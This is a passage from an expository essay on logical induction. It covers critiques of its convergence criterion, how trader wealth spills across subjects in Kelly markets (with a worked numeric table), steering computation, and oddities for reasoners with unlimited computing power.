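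Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for all logical inductors. Their argument requires only that a computer can calculate the prices and that the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches a dollar. It therefore applies to any computable reasoner that becomes certain of theorems and of nothing else, whether or not it uses traders. The objection is serious, but it applies to the task rather than to markets in particular.

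nostalgebraist, who posted in a forum debate as IAFF User 240, criticized the criterion itself. It tells us whether a trader can make unlimited profits, but not how soon the reasoner corrects the error that the trader exploits. We can find where a function equals zero by using its slope to get closer at each step, or by testing every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both methods eventually get as close as we like, but only one is useful, and a guarantee about the limit doesn't distinguish between them.

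Another of nostalgebraist's examples was a version of the algorithm that stops adding traders at some extremely late date. This version would lose the guarantee against all efficient traders without changing any price that a living person will see. If the guarantee makes no difference to those prices, it's hard to see how it could be evidence that they are good.

Defenders of logical induction gave several replies:

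- Proving that a method gets there eventually is trivial for finding the zero of a function, but it was not trivial for logical beliefs.
- Stopping the list early keeps the guarantees that depend on traders already in the pool. A single trader can follow many patterns at once.
- A uniform deadline for all traders would be impossible. Consider a million mutually exclusive claims about the last six digits of some enormous calculation. Any reasoner who can't do the calculation has to price most of them at about a millionth of a dollar or less. A trader with the right answer built in could then multiply its money a million times.
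- Although the date of each error is unpredictable, the algorithm limits how much each trader can gain in total.

nostalgebraist accepted that a uniform deadline was out of reach but saw this as "a failure of the framework". If the most obvious improvement on a standard is impossible, researchers may have chosen the wrong standard. The limits on each trader's gains don't fully answer this, because they come from the algorithm and its starting weights. Two reasoners can both meet the criterion while one corrects a simple error in a week and the other takes longer than the age of the universe.

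The debate then turned to the order of the traders. Someone fitting a curve to data usually tries a straight line first and moves to more complicated curves only when the data justify it. Trying the curves in a random order would also work eventually. One defender suggested similarly listing traders by program length, since simple patterns are more likely to matter. nostalgebraist thought this could work, but that the success would then be due to the ordering rather than the criterion. Another defender agreed that a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor, partly because finding the prices is so hard.

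### What a trader's wealth measures

Some participants in the 2026 discussion wanted to treat a trader's wealth as a measure of how true its model is. But wealth also reflects luck and the size of the trader's bets, as the earlier examples showed, and traders compete for wealth in a way that theories do not compete for truth. If a designer splits one successful trader into a thousand nearly identical ones, each has a thousandth of the money but is just as accurate. Even a very knowledgeable trader earns nothing from a correct price it agrees with.

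The best reply is that the reasoner's beliefs are the prices, so nobody needs to read the wealth figures. In a Kelly market, splitting a trader into identical copies leaves every price unchanged. This defends using wealth inside the market, but not using it to score theories. In logical induction, the wealth figures also depend on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed.

### Earning on one subject and spending on another

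A trader that does well on one subject gains influence over every other subject it bets on. Suppose a Kelly market alternates between questions in arithmetic and questions in set theory, and each bet settles before the next question. Trader A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in arithmetic and 0.4 in set theory, while Trader B gives it 0.5 and 0.6.

Each arithmetic question multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each set theory question multiplies it by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. One question of each kind multiplies it by 1.2, so A eventually holds almost all the wealth. If the two start with equal wealth, the market's probability for the right answer to the first set theory question is 0.47. After 20 questions in each subject, this has fallen to 0.40, because A's gains from arithmetic also give it more influence over the set theory prices.

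Now suppose trader C joins at the start with as much money as each of the others. C is no better at set theory than B, but never bets on arithmetic.

| Probability of the right answer | First question, A and B | After 20 questions in each subject, A and B | After 20 questions in each subject, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Set theory | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By this time C has more than 99 percent of the wealth and A has about 0.2 percent, but A still sets the arithmetic price because C does not trade on arithmetic. B had lost too much money on arithmetic to correct the set theory price.

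Logical induction has the same weakness. If a trader has a budget of $1 and has made $9 on arithmetic, Budgeter lets it lose up to $10 on set theory. The pool also contains programs that counter this weakness, including some that copy only the trader's arithmetic bets and some that bet only on set theory. If errors in arithmetic prices produced unlimited income, a program making only the arithmetic bets could exploit the market, which logical induction rules out. The income must therefore run out, provided those bets put only a limited amount at risk.

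This reply works in the long run, but how soon depends on where the narrower traders are on the list. A trader that separates a generalist's good bets from its bad ones may need a longer program, which may come much later on the list and so start with much less money. A designer with a finite pool can avoid the delay by giving each trader a separate account for each subject. But then someone has to decide what the subjects are, and a trader could no longer use its winnings from arithmetic to back a sound idea about set theory.

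### Choosing what to think about

The logical induction algorithm cannot focus its computation on a particular question, the way people who want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can spend their time on related problems. Each day it runs every active trader and prices all the sentences they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues list this limitation among their open problems and see "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations."

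Competition for wealth gives traders no reason to save computation for important sentences, because they pay nothing for computation and earn as much from an irrelevant sentence as from an important one. Charging them for computing time would discourage waste, but informed traders would again lose wealth because information costs more than it earns.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest having a separate program decide how to use the computer's time. It would use a logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to bear on Goldbach's conjecture, and would sometimes choose to run the inductor for longer. The designer can also choose a theorem prover that works on results related to the conjecture first, because the inductor's guarantees hold for any deductive process.

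The auction from the theory of bounded rational agents is a poor fit for the steering program, where one of the options would be "run this calculation next". The auction rewards each choice only for what happens in the same round, but a calculation may not prove useful until much later. Extending the auction to longer plans leads to the problems with forced sales and rich incumbents described earlier.

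### Reasoners with unlimited computing power

The survival theorems give their strongest guarantees when some trader is correct. A reasoner with unlimited computing power can ensure this by including every computable predictor as a trader, provided the world follows computable rules. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence of observations, the bound for Kelly markets limits the reasoner's total log loss to 1,000 × log 2, or about 693, however long the sequence is. Prices converge to the true probabilities, and the mistaken traders' share of wealth falls to zero.

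But such a reasoner gains little from thinking of itself as a market. If every hypothesis predicts every observation and bets by the Kelly rule, wealth shifts between hypotheses exactly as Bayes' rule shifts probability. Traders that can predict only one thing are unnecessary, because some hypothesis in the pool predicts everything that a computer can predict.

In mathematics, a reasoner with unlimited computing power has little need for traders. It can check every possible proof, so it remains uncertain only about sentences that the axioms do not decide. Because bets on those sentences never settle, traders' gains and losses cannot correct the prices.

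The logical induction criterion also has an odd consequence for a reasoner that has finished thinking. Suppose its prices obey the laws of probability and never change. Take 20 sentences for which the axioms rule out no combination of truth values. There are 2²⁰ such combinations and their prices add up to a dollar, so at least one costs less than a millionth of a dollar.

A trader spends a dollar on that combination and gets more than a million shares, which are worth more than a million dollars in one plausible world. The next day the trader sells them at the same price, gets its dollar back, and does the same with 21 sentences, then 22. It never risks more than a dollar, and its best possible result keeps doubling, so it exploits the market by the official definition, although it never makes any money. The prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit also don't change from day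 to day, so they fail the criterion that the inductor itself meets. One suggested repair is to ignore gains that occur only in worlds with a combined probability of zero.

The case for using traders is stronger for a reasoner with limited computing power, because none of its programs contains the whole truth and it has to combine fragments of knowledge. However, such a reasoner can't run the full algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a smaller experiment, with a limited subject, a collection of very fast traders, and an approximate search for stable prices. They leave open whether this smaller version would learn logical patterns well.

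A small market of this kind would lose the guarantee against all efficient traders. But if its traders were Kelly bettors and each bet settled before the next was placed, the bound for Kelly markets would apply from the first day, even if each trader bet only on the questions it knew about.
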